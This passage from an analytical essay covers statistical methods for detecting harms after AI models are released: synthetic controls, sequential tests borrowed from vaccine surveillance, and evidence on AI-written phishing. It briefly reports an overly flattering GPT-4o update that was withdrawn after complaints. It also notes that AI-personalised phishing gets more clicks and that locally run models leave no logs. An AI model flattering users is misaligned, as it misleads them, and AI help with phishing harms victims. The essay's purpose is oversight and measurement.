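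*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, explains how people who evade a block make its estimated effect smaller. The analysis averages the effect over everyone in the country, including people who kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. If a ban cuts a harm by 10% among users who lose access, but 60% of users evade it, the measured fall is only 4%.

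Bans by model-sharing sites have a similar problem. When Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned deepfakes of real people, users moved about 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face, according to investigations that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites. Copies people had already downloaded kept working.

**Retirements.** If a model was causing harm, withdrawing it should reduce that harm, and companies usually announce the date. GPT-4o is a possible test case, with two complications. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored it for paying users after a backlash, and ended developers' access in February 2026. The restoration makes the first date a less clear cutoff, and the backlash changes what people report. Dai and colleagues counted about 700 posts a day on the ChatGPT forum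 in the week after GPT-5 came out, against a three-year average of 125.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch away from GPT-4o as a natural experiment, but it looks only at posts from the first 48 hours, so it measures how upset users were rather than whether harm fell. It recommends gradual rollouts and a period in which both models are available, to make the loss easier for users attached to the old model. If companies recorded when each group of users switched, regulators could also use a gradual rollout to compare harm between groups that had switched and groups that hadn't.

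**Control series.** The best study applying these designs to an AI harm examines a law rather than a model. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for deepfake pornography, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether deepfake pornography became rarer on three other sites.

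For each site, the two researchers built a **synthetic control**, a mix of the site's other pornography sections weighted to follow the deepfake section closely before the event. If the two then separate, the gap is the estimated effect. On one site, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control. On the second site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, and on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posts to a section where most people were asking for deepfakes rose by 3,294. They conclude that the events moved activity elsewhere instead of suppressing it.

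To see whether chance could explain the gaps, the study repeated the analysis on each control section, as if the law had targeted that section instead. On the first site, the real gap was the most extreme of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. For 4chan there were only ten sections to rank, so the p-value couldn't go below 0.1, however large the effect. A regulator with few comparison harms will have the same problem.

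The first site's posts had begun to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with the date moved back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and the divergence became much sharper. They can't tell whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. I'd add a third possibility, that image generators improved that spring. Better generators would increase AI-made posts without affecting the other sections, so the synthetic control wouldn't remove their effect.

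To check whether a jump in reported incidents at a model's release is unusual, the analyst can run the same test on many placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If 19 placebo dates all give smaller jumps, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If four of them give larger jumps, it is 5/20, and the jump at the release isn't unusual. This method needs a long series with enough months without relevant events. Placebo dates a month apart also share most of their data, so 19 of them provide less evidence than 19 independent tests.

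### How large a rise would be visible

Suppose police receive 16,000 phishing reports a month and the count varies independently by 10%, or 1,600, from month to month. The regulator compares the 12 months before a release with the 12 months after. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

1,600 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 653 reports

A real rise must be about 2.8 standard errors for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is an increase of 1,830 reports a month, or about 11%.

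Suppose fraudsters use the model in 5% of phishing attacks and it increases the number of those attacks by 20%. The total rises by 5% × 20% = 1%, or 160 reports a month. The test would find a statistically significant change about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the model had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% rise, regulators would need over 130 years of monthly reports before the release and as many after it.

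The 11% is also optimistic. If the regulator has to estimate a trend as well as a step, as it nearly always should, the smallest detectable rise roughly doubles, to about 23%. If half of each month's deviation carries over to the next, the smallest detectable rise is about 18% even without estimating a trend.

A control series helps only if it moves closely with phishing. If both series vary by 10% and their correlation is r, the ratio between them varies by about 10% × √(2 × (1 − r)). With r at 0.8, the smallest detectable rise falls from 11% to about 7%. With r below 0.5, the control adds more noise than it removes. Detecting a 1% rise would take a correlation of 0.996, and two kinds of crime are unlikely to track each other that closely.

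A narrower case definition helps more. Each series in the table below has the same 10% variation, plus the chance variation that comes with smaller counts. Every report in the last three rows describes harm caused by the model, and those rows differ only in how many such cases investigators identify.

| Series | Reports a month | Rise after the release | Smallest detectable rise | Same, allowing for a trend |
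|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phishing | 16,000 | 1% | 11% | 23% |
| Emails with signs of AI writing | 4,000 | 4% | 12% | 23% |
| Emails linked to the model | 800 | 20% | 12% | 24% |
| One in ten of those linked | 80 | 20% | 17% | 34% |
| One in 40 of those linked | 20 | 20% | 28% | 56% |

The regulator can detect the effect when it can isolate the model's own cases and has at least several dozen a month. Narrowing to AI-written emails isn't enough, because the model wrote only a fifth of them. If the test allows for a trend, it would detect the rise only about 63% of the time, even with the series of 800.

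The definition of linked emails needs to apply before the release as well as after it. If the series counts only emails from the new version, it starts at zero and will rise whether or not harm does. Counting emails from any of the provider's models avoids this.

A count of phishing attributed to one model also rises when fraudsters switch to it from a competitor, even if there are no extra victims. A count of all phishing avoids this problem but is too noisy to show the model's effect. One compromise is to narrow the count by type of victim or message instead of by tool. Suppose a model writes 60% of the phishing in a language that few fraudsters speak. If it makes those attacks 20% more numerous, phishing in that language rises by 12%, which is about the smallest rise that can be detected when the series has no trend. Switching between tools doesn't affect this count, because it includes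 emails that people or other models wrote.

### A break credited to tools that did not exist yet

Some analysts use an algorithm to find when a series changed, then look for an event that might explain the change, instead of testing a release date. Abraham and colleagues did this with their 296 deepfake incidents, which run from March 2017 to September 2025.

They had no count of how many people make deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects with a star. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They then fitted a negative binomial model with this index as the exposure, a curved time trend and a measure of public attention. The algorithm searched for lasting shifts in the incidents that the model didn't predict.

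The analysis found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. Abraham and colleagues write that this coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

Harm did not change when Roop and FaceFusion were released. A developer created the Roop project on GitHub on 28 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, an entry in a directory of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion* gives 17 August 2023 as that project's creation date. The tools appeared 14 and 17 months after the break they are supposed to explain.

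The explanation would have been doubtful even with the right dates, because the exposure index includes the stars of Roop and FaceFusion. The model therefore subtracts the rise in incidents that would be proportional to these tools' popularity before the algorithm searches for a break. The tools' popularity, at least as measured by stars, doesn't explain any shift that remains.

The date of the break is also uncertain. When the team varied how fast stars lose their weight, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. A version with more segments put the start of the high-risk period in January 2023. As in the self-driving car analysis, the dates in the main results all fall a multiple of five months after the start of the series, so the algorithm probably couldn't have placed a break more precisely than that.

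The team also set the model's extra variation to 1.5, which fits the data much worse than the best value, 0.5. They explain that low values left the remaining series too smooth for the algorithm to find breaks. The overall pattern, a quiet period followed by a lasting high one, remains when these settings change, and the raw counts also stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. But this consistency is weaker evidence for any particular date, which is needed to attribute the rise to a tool.

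The paper's tests of individual events have a different problem. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after each of 22 laws, policies and other events. After TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020, risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations, a statistically significant drop that the team takes as evidence that early action by platforms worked. After Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019, risk rose by almost exactly as much, also significantly. The database averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in this period, so the six months around TikTok's change probably contained one or two. Running the same comparison on placebo dates would have shown how often swings this large occur without an event.

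After finding a break, an analyst can especially easily match it to a language model release because there are so many releases. If releases happen at random at a rate of r a month, the chance that at least one falls in the w months before any given date is 1 − e^(−rw). Dai and colleagues listed 12 major OpenAI releases in three years, or one every three months. At that rate, a break on a random date has a 63% chance of falling within three months after an OpenAI release. If the analyst would accept a release from any large company, and there is one a month, the chance is 95%.

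## Monitoring continuously without constant false alarms

Checking one release date takes one test, but a regulator that checks 20 models for 15 kinds of harm every week runs 20 × 15 × 52 = 15,600 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, about 780 of them would raise an alarm even if no model had become more harmful.

Many of those alarms would be repeats, because each week's data on a model include nearly all of the previous week's. But an analyst who applies an ordinary 5% test to a growing set of data 50 times still has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm. Nearly 100 of the 300 combinations of model and harm would therefore look dangerous at some point in the year. Shrinkage doesn't prevent this, because it guards against small counts in a single check and doesn't adjust for the number of checks.

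A **sequential test** sets a stricter threshold so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays at, say, 5%.

### The test that vaccine researchers use

American researchers met this problem in the early 2000s, when they began checking new vaccines every week. They first borrowed a test from industrial quality control, in which the analyst picks a specific increase in risk and checks whether the data fit it better than they fit no increase. Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that the team tested one childhood vaccine for a 20% increase and for a doubling, and got opposite answers. Suppose researchers expect 100 cases and see 120. A 20% increase fits better than no increase, but no increase fits far better than a doubling, so the result depends on which increase the analyst picked.

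The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by estimating the increase from the data. His maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number that researchers would expect if the vaccine had no effect, m. The best-fitting increase is c / m. The logarithm of how much better it fits than no increase is

**LLR = c × ln(c / m) − (c − m)**

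The statistic counts as zero when c is no larger than m. With 20 cases when 10 were expected, it is 20 × ln 2 − 10 = 3.86.

In a single test, 20 cases when 10 are expected would be strong evidence, since 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.35% of the time. In continuous monitoring, the same result is borderline. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds for different planned lengths of monitoring, measured by the number of expected cases at which monitoring stops. The thresholds rise with the planned length because longer monitoring creates more opportunities for a false alarm.

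| Planned length (expected cases) | Threshold | Are 20 cases against 10 a signal? | Chance of detecting a 50% rise | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.47 | Yes | 28% | 69% |
| 20 | 3.63 | Yes | 45% | 92% |
| 50 | 3.82 | Yes | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.95 | No | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The same 20 cases are a signal if the regulator plans to stop monitoring at 60 expected cases (threshold 3.856) but not if it plans to stop at 80 (threshold 3.911). The regulator therefore has to publish the planned stopping point before monitoring starts.

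It also helps to require a minimum number of cases before any alarm, because otherwise a single very early case can set one off. Preventing those early alarms allows a lower threshold afterwards at the same 5% error rate. In a plan of 20 expected cases, requiring at least six lowers the threshold from 3.63 to 3.00. The chance of detecting a doubling rises from 92% to 95%, and the average wait falls slightly. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six cases. Silva and Kulldorff (2026) provide free software, *Sequential*, for other designs.

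Suppose police normally receive five phishing complaints a week linked to a provider's models, and the regulator plans to monitor for 20 weeks, in which 100 complaints would be expected at that rate. When the test detects a doubling, it does so after 9.3 expected complaints on average, or just under two weeks. When it detects a 50% rise, it takes about six weeks on average.

These figures assume that the regulator knows the baseline rate exactly, because this version of the test, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes, treats that rate as free of error. If the regulator expects five complaints a week but the true baseline has risen to 7.5 for unrelated reasons, the test will treat this as a 50% rise and signal 98% of the time, even if the model is causing no extra harm.

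### One true alarm and one false one

The researchers built maxSPRT for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health organisations that works with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each organisation sends a few simple counts every week, such as how many people received a vaccine and how many of them later had a given diagnosis.

Its best-known true alarm concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Weekly monitoring showed more seizures than expected, with a peak seven to ten days after the injection. Follow-up studies found that children given the combined vaccine were about twice as likely to have a seizure as those given the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then recommended separate injections for most children's first dose.

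*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of monitoring five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Nine of the ten signals were spurious. With 25 to 35 combinations and a 5% error rate for each, chance alone should have produced one or two. Most of the rest presumably came from other causes the paper lists, such as poor estimates of background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. Sequential tests correct for chance but not for these problems.

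A later false alarm shows how a comparison group can produce a misleading result. Between November 2022 and January 2023, the system signalled that Pfizer's updated Covid booster might cause ischaemic strokes, which result from a blocked blood vessel, in people aged 65 and over. The analysis used a different sequential method from maxSPRT and compared people in the first three weeks after their booster with similar people in weeks four to six after theirs. Shimabukuro and Klein (2023), in *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety*, reported 130 strokes in the first period and 92 in the second, an adjusted ratio of 1.47. The signal had lasted seven weeks by then.

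Investigators then compared both groups with people who were eligible for the booster but hadn't had it. Recently boosted people had strokes at about the same rate as the unboosted group (1.07 times), while people in the second period had them at a lower rate (0.76 times). The original ratio was therefore high mainly because the stroke rate in the second period was low. By April, Shimabukuro (2023) reported in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* that the last ten weekly analyses had shown no signal, that the ratio against people without the booster was 1.01, and that other monitoring systems had shown no sign of the problem. A possible interaction with some flu vaccines was still being studied. The CDC kept recommending the booster throughout and said in its statement on the signal that every signal needs confirmation from formal studies.

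An occasional alarm of this kind is expected. The team monitored 23 outcomes for two vaccines in two adult age groups, or up to 92 combinations. At its 1% threshold, the team would get about one false alarm even if it checked each combination only once.

Trends over time can also reverse a result. When Davis's team tried the system on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier trials had shown the opposite. The health organisations had probably become better at recording seizures by the time the newer vaccine came into use. Once the team adjusted for the trend, the newer vaccine looked safer. New AI models have the same disadvantage, because people get better at recognising and recording AI harms between one release and the next.

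Monitoring can also reassure people. After a few reports of a rare nerve disorder following a meningitis vaccine, the weekly data showed no more cases than expected, and vaccination continued.

### A test that needs only reports and population shares

Most AI harms have no equivalent of health records, so a regulator can't calculate m. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that uses only the reports and each group's share of the people exposed. If young men are 10% of vaccinated people but 30% of those who report a side effect, they are over-represented threefold. The analyst chooses a tolerance, β, and tests whether a group's share of reports exceeds β times μ, its share of the people exposed.

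The most useful version works like gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The stake, λ, is between 0 and 1 and can depend only on earlier reports. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

- **1 + λ × (1 − βμ)** if the report comes from the group
- **1 − λ × βμ** if it doesn't

If the group's true share of reports is βμ or less, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the money can't grow on average, whatever the stakes. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that $1 ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. Because this limit holds over the whole monitoring period, an analyst can check after every report and stop or carry on at will, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5% or less. The stakes affect only how fast the test detects a real excess, and the paper uses a formula that raises them as evidence builds up.

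To monitor several groups, the analyst divides the permitted error rate among them. With 29 groups and an overall error rate of 10%, each group's money has to reach 29 / 0.1 = $290 to trigger an alarm.

Dai and colleagues replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination in the United States. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and set β to 2. They also ran two simpler tests that count each group's reports and compare the count with a rising threshold. The error-rate guarantee for one of these tests is approximate and holds only in large samples.

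| Test | Guarantee | Men aged 18–29 flagged in 2021 | Boys aged 12–17 flagged in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count, approximate | Large samples only | After 34 reports, 22 February | After 256 reports, 10 May |
| Betting | Any number of reports | After 61 reports, 23 March | After 241 reports, 8 May |
| Simple count, exact | Any number of reports | After 69 reports, 28 March | After 530 reports, 30 May |

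All three tests correctly flagged young men first. They flagged boys later, partly because 12- to 15-year-olds became eligible for vaccination only in May. The replay had the benefit of hindsight, since the team already knew to look at myocarditis. The team also estimated each group's share of vaccinations by multiplying the share for its age by the share for its sex.

A group can also be over-represented because its members are keener to report. The paper handles this with the **report-to-incidence ratio**, the number of reports a group sends, including mistaken ones, for each harm it suffers. For any group,

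**over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio)**

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population. If over-representation is at least 1.75, and the group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, the relative risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The 1.25 is an assumption, and nothing in the reports can confirm it.

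A second bound concerns the rate of harm itself and requires assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed people report. The team used it to set β = 2 in the myocarditis replay. They assumed that unharmed members of any group report at no more than twice the population's average rate, so a group that reports at a higher rate must include some people who were harmed.

A second experiment, on American mortgage records, checked whether flagged groups really were worse off. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt. The researchers knew who had suffered it, and simulated who would complain. In every simulation, the first group that the betting test flagged had an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98. The approximate count was faster but less reliable. In one simulation where people with poor finances complained most, the first group it flagged had an average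 relative risk of only 1.05. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting test more cautious, but increased the average number of reports it needed from a few hundred to between 4,600 and 16,400.

### Using model versions as the groups

Both experiments use demographic groups, though the paper mentions batches of a medicine as another possibility. Nobody appears to have applied the test to versions of an AI model. This would mean replacing a group's share of the population with a version's share of use, and every report would have to name the version.

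Suppose a version handles 20% of a chatbot service's conversations and the regulator sets β at 1.5. The regulator is then testing whether the version accounts for more than 30% of reports. If its real share is 50%, the best stake is about 0.95. The gambler's money grows by two-thirds with each report that names the version and shrinks by 29% with each report that doesn't, so ten reports, five of each kind, multiply it by about 2.4. A regulator monitoring 20 versions at a 5% error rate needs the money to reach $400, which takes about 70 reports. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the regulator has to learn the best stake along the way.

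An error in the usage share can produce the same alarm. Suppose the version came out on the 19th of a 30-day month and immediately took half the traffic. Its share of the month's conversations is 12 / 30 × 50% = 20%. An analyst who starts the test on release day but uses the monthly share will see half the reports naming a version that appears to have only 20% of use. The alarm will come after about 70 reports, although the version is no more harmful than the others. More data won't help, because the apparent evidence of harm will keep growing as long as the share is wrong.

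The regulator can include this error in the bound. If the model's true share of use could be up to 1.25 times its recorded share, and its harms could be reported at up to 1.25 times the average rate, over-representation of 1.75 implies a relative risk of at least 1.75 / (1.25 × 1.25) = 1.12. If publicity makes people twice as likely to report harms from a new version, the bound falls below 1 and the alarm is no longer evidence that the version raises harm.

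The test can miss harm from popular versions. A version with 70% of use can't be over-represented more than 1.43-fold, because its share of reports can't exceed 100%, so a test with β at 1.5 could never flag it. New default models often take most of a service's traffic, so the regulator needs to set β lower for them or use a test based on counts, such as maxSPRT.

Phishing also breaks the assumption that reports arrive independently. In the example, 12 consecutive reports naming the version are enough to raise $1 above $400, and one gang with one mailing list could produce them in an afternoon. Analysts should count each fraud campaign once or limit how many of its reports enter the test. As with disproportionality, an alarm may mean only that fraudsters have switched to this version.

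The larger obstacle is that suitable reports are scarce. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individuals' reports about a particular AI system and analyses them together. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update after about a week because enough users complained on social media. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts worked as a crude way of adding up complaints, and that complaints about subtler faults would not spread as well. They also argue that the growth in Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, which they dated to GPT-4o's release, could have been detected almost as it happened.

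### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Dividing the error rate among more comparisons lengthens the wait less than one might expect. In the version example, the money grows exponentially, so the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. With the best stake, the threshold for one version is $20, which takes about 34 reports to reach. For 20 versions it is $400 and takes 69 reports, and for 300 it is $6,000 and takes 100 reports, about three times as long as for one version.

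A permanent monitoring system can't keep its chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5% unless it becomes harder and harder to trigger. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, points out that some methods that limit the share of false alarms raise their thresholds over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change. That delay would be a problem in monitoring AI, because fraudsters may find a way round a model's safeguards a year after its release.

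Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that some compromise is unavoidable. If a system will eventually raise a false alarm even when nothing has changed, then an analyst who waits for the first alarm in that situation will always have a false one, however long it took. They propose limiting errors in proportion to the time spent monitoring, which for a regulator would mean a limit on false alarms per year.

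One method they use keeps a running total for each series. Every week, the analyst adds one to last week's total and multiplies the result by a likelihood ratio, which is how much better the new figure fits a raised rate of harm than the normal rate. Adding one each week amounts to placing a fresh bet that the change starts now, so months of quiet data don't delay the detection of a late change. If nothing has changed, the total takes at least b weeks on average to reach a threshold of b. With 300 series and 52 weeks, the budget gives the threshold:

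**threshold = 15,600 / false alarms accepted per year**

The table gives rough detection delays for rises of one and two standard deviations in the weekly figure. These delays apply if the weekly figures are independent and roughly normally distributed, and if the rise is the size the analyst planned for.

| False alarms accepted per year | Threshold | Weeks to detect a rise of one standard deviation | Weeks to detect a rise of two |
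|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 312 | 11 | 3 |
| 12 | 1,300 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 15,600 | 19 | 5 |
| One every ten years | 156,000 | 24 | 6 |

Cutting false alarms from 50 a year to one delays the detection of a small rise by about eight weeks and of a large one by two. Very strict thresholds are therefore acceptable for harms that would rise sharply, but they cause long delays for harms that would rise slowly.

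The regulator doesn't have to divide the false-alarm budget equally among the series. It could give the 20 series on the gravest harms, such as chatbots encouraging suicide, a threshold of 100, and the other 280 a threshold of 10,000. The first group would produce at most about ten false alarms a year and the second between one and two, keeping the total at roughly 12. The regulator would detect a rise of one standard deviation in about nine weeks for the gravest harms and 18 for the rest, instead of 14 for all of them.

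Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a method that limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. It lowers the threshold when several series show strong evidence at once, so that if ten do, each needs only a tenth of the evidence that one alone would need. This suits a regulator that expects a release to affect many kinds of harm at once.

All these budgets count only false alarms caused by chance. Vaccine monitoring produced nine spurious signals where chance should have produced one or two, five to seven times the planned number. If the same held for AI, a regulator that budgeted for 12 false alarms a year would have to investigate 60 to 85. Regulators can measure systematic errors, such as a wrong baseline, with negative controls and include them in the threshold, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*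 does for maxSPRT. A regulator without enough staff for that many investigations should monitor fewer series, because raising the threshold does little about alarms caused by a wrong baseline.

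## What the evidence on AI-written phishing shows

Phishing has more public data than most AI-related harms. The FBI counts complaints, researchers have measured how much malicious email AI writes, and a large experiment has tested whether AI-written emails fool more people. None of these sources records which model wrote an email, so a regulator can use them to study whether AI is increasing phishing in general but can learn very little from them about any one model.

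### Complaints to the FBI

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The figures below come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which the FBI released in April 2026. Spoofing means disguising the sender of a message or call. Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal poses as someone such as a company's chief executive or supplier to get someone to send money.

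| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Losses in those complaints | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Business email compromise complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Government impersonation complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Investment fraud complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |

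Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years, while losses from phishing grew 11.5-fold. Nearly all of the fall in complaints came in 2024. Complaints of every kind rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, from 859,532 (PYMNTS, *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, 2026) to 1,008,597.

This is partly because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. Phishing covers the use of unsolicited emails, texts and calls, supposedly from a legitimate company, to request personal details or passwords. If the fraudster then empties the victim's bank account, the complaint may go under another type. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, in which criminals may pose as a bank's support staff, with losses of $359.7 million. Losses in all phishing complaints were $144 million lower, so at least that much of the account-takeover losses must be under other types.

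The types listed for 2025 add up to 768,452 complaints, which leaves about 240,000, or 24% of the total, without a listed type. The share was also 24% in 2024. Complaints listed as phishing fell by only 1,846 between the two years, while those without a listed type grew by more than 32,000. If more than about 6% of those extra complaints concerned phishing, total phishing complaints rose in 2025.

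### The FBI's new AI label

The AI label that the FBI introduced in 2025 appears on 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million. One year of data can't show a trend, and a second year won't help much, because victims and FBI staff will be more used to looking for AI by then.

The label applies to any complaint that contains "a reference to artificial intelligence". SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million a floor, since many victims don't realise that a fraudster used AI. But a complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" would presumably get the label too, even if the criminals used no AI.

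AI-labelled complaints make up 6% of investment fraud complaints but only 0.4% of phishing complaints, or 803. Their average loss was about $12,800, compared with about $1,100 for other phishing complaints. People who lose a lot of money probably describe the fraud in more detail, which makes them more likely to mention AI, so we can't conclude from this gap that AI makes phishing twelve times as costly.

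The FBI could probably build the missing trend from complaints it already holds. The label depends on what the complaint says, so analysts could apply the same rule to complaints from 2022 to 2024. Those filed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would show how often victims mentioned AI when few fraudsters were using language models. The results would still partly reflect victims' growing awareness of AI, but they would be much more useful than a series that starts in 2025.

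### How much malicious email AI writes

The emails are better evidence than complaints because analysts can examine them without relying on what the victim noticed. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. The emails date from February 2022 to April 2025, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

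Nobody can know for certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. But people almost certainly wrote all the emails sent before ChatGPT, so any that a detector flags are almost certainly false alarms. The team calibrated three detectors using these earlier emails and AI-written emails it generated itself, then took its main estimates from the most precise detector.

By April 2025, language models were writing at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise attempts. All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's launch. The figures are minimums because a detector tuned to avoid false alarms misses some AI text, but they could be slightly too high if people's writing has come to resemble AI's since 2022. If the false alarm rate had risen to 5% and the detector missed no AI text, correcting for its errors would lower the 51% to 48% and the 14% to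 just under 10%. The finding about spam would still hold, but the one about business email compromise would be weaker.

Neither figure measures how much phishing is AI-written. Spam includes a lot of unwanted advertising, and business email compromise is a small, targeted kind of fraud. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) wrongly applies the 51% to malicious email in general. The monitor's software also classified the research as an AI incident or hazard, so a regulator who counted entries would have counted a study as a case of harm.

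Estimates for phishing itself can be much higher. Chen and colleagues cite 82% from KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training. A looser definition of AI use may explain much of the gap.

Comparing the email study with the FBI's figures gives a rough idea of how often victims recognise AI. If 14% of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints in 2025 involved AI-written emails, that would be about 3,470 complaints, but the FBI's AI label appears on only 135. Victims would therefore have mentioned AI in about 4% of cases. The estimate assumes that AI-written emails succeed as often as others and that Barracuda's customers are similar to the people who complain to the FBI, but it is probably good enough to show that the label would miss most of this fraud.

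Elizabeth Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that AI's share of spam climbed steadily until early 2024, rose sharply in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. AI's share of business email compromise spiked at just over a tenth in July 2023.

Greenberg doesn't attribute either jump to a model, but candidates are easy to find. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and both Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Releases are so frequent that one coinciding with a jump is weak evidence that the model caused it. One large spam operation switching to AI could also cause a jump, because the study counts emails rather than senders.

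### Whether AI-written emails fool more people

A rise in the share of phishing emails written by AI increases harm only if fraudsters send more emails or if the AI-written ones work better than those they replace. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI-written phishing emails work in an experiment with about 7,700 people at one university.

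The experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training. Participants knew an exercise was coming but not exactly when. The researchers sent the emails over two weeks, and anyone who clicked a link reached a page explaining the exercise. The university's spam filter let all the emails through by arrangement. People wrote some of the emails and AI wrote the others, and the emails were either generic or personal.

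| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by people | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% for the first row is a share of emails sent, but the other rows use emails delivered. With either denominator, personalised AI emails got well over twice as many clicks as generic ones, which the paper describes as almost tripling the click rate. Generic AI emails did no better than generic human ones. People wrote the most effective emails, but writing 100 of them took nearly 12 hours, whereas the AI emails cost about three cents each.

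The comparison probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the personalised emails went only to people about whom the researchers had found public information. Most of the generic emails went to a "default" group, apparently people with no such information, who clicked less. Among people with public information, about 6% clicked on generic emails, rather than 4%. The click rate for personalised AI emails was about 1.8 times that, rather than 2.6 times. Only about 600 people in this comparison received generic emails, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 2.6.

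The click rates also don't transfer easily to other settings. Czybik and colleagues cite another trial, with more than 36,000 participants, in which AI-written emails had click rates above 30%. After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or send money before there is a loss. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own machines, so criminals who copied the method would leave no logs with an AI provider.

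### What security companies count

The FBI's figures end in 2025. More recent figures come from companies that sell email filters, and they vary widely. Proofpoint's phishing detections rose 4.5-fold in Europe, six-fold in the UK and 1.5-fold worldwide in data covering July 2025 to September 2026, according to *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026). Hornetsecurity analysed more than 70 billion emails and found a rise of just over 20% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Email blind spots are back to bite security teams*.

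The periods may differ, but so does the mix of customers, and a detection isn't a victim. A detection is an email that a company's software classified as phishing:

**detections = emails customers receive × share that are phishing × share of phishing the software catches**

Suppose a company's customers receive 10 million emails in a year, 1% of them phishing, and its software catches 80% of those, or 80,000. The next year they receive 12 million emails, still 1% phishing, and better software catches 96%. Detections rise to 115,200 although phishing is the same share of email. That is a 44% increase, close to Proofpoint's worldwide rise. Better software also lets fewer phishing emails reach people, so it can raise detections while reducing complaints.

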